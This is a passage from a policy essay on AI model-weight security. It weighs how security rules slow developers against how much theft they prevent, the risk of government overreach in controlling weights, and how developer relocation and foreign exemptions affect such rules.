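Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead of their foreign rivals, and a security rule slows them by 10%. They lose 1.2 months of their lead each year. Suppose also that a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and that the rule makes such a theft 20 percentage points less likely each year. The rule then saves an average of 20% of six months, which is also 1.2 months, so the two effects cancel out. The slowdown takes away 1.2 months a year whatever the size of the lead, but the rule saves 2.4 months a year if the lead is 12 months and only 0.6 if it is three. A government that wants security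 rules to preserve its lead should therefore look hard for defences that don't slow researchers down, especially if the lead is small.

**The government could gain too much control.** Officials who run the building where a company keeps its weights could copy the model, cut off access or demand that the company help with surveillance. A government that only pays for security can threaten to stop paying. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models shows that AI companies and the government don't always want the same things. The danger is greatest if AI becomes powerful enough that whoever controls the best model can ignore courts and elections.

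Some forms of help carry less of this risk. An agency can warn a developer or test its defences without holding a copy of the weights. A law can include two safeguards that Anthropic suggests, requiring regulators to go to court before they punish a company and to treat all developers alike. A public data centre needs stronger limits, such as hardware that lets the developer run the model but prevents the building's owner from reading the weights. That hardware would also help protect the weights from spies among the government's staff.

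**Developers could move, and foreign rivals are exempt.** A developer can't escape New York's law by moving its offices, because the law covers models that operate in the state. The EU also regulates models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. To avoid these laws, a developer would have to give up customers in rich markets. A developer could more easily move a model it uses only for its own research, because that model has no customers. A country could respond by making its security rules a condition for exporting advanced chips, so that the rules also applied to foreign developers who buy them.

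Foreign exemptions also matter less for security rules than for many others. If one country limits pollution, factories may move abroad and keep polluting. But if American developers have the best models, protecting those models keeps them from thieves even if every foreign developer has poor security. This benefit shrinks as foreign models catch up, because a thief could then steal an equally good one elsewhere. American rules would then need matching rules abroad. Other countries might accept them out of self-interest, since a government that has spent billions on its own AI developers doesn't want spies to steal their models either.
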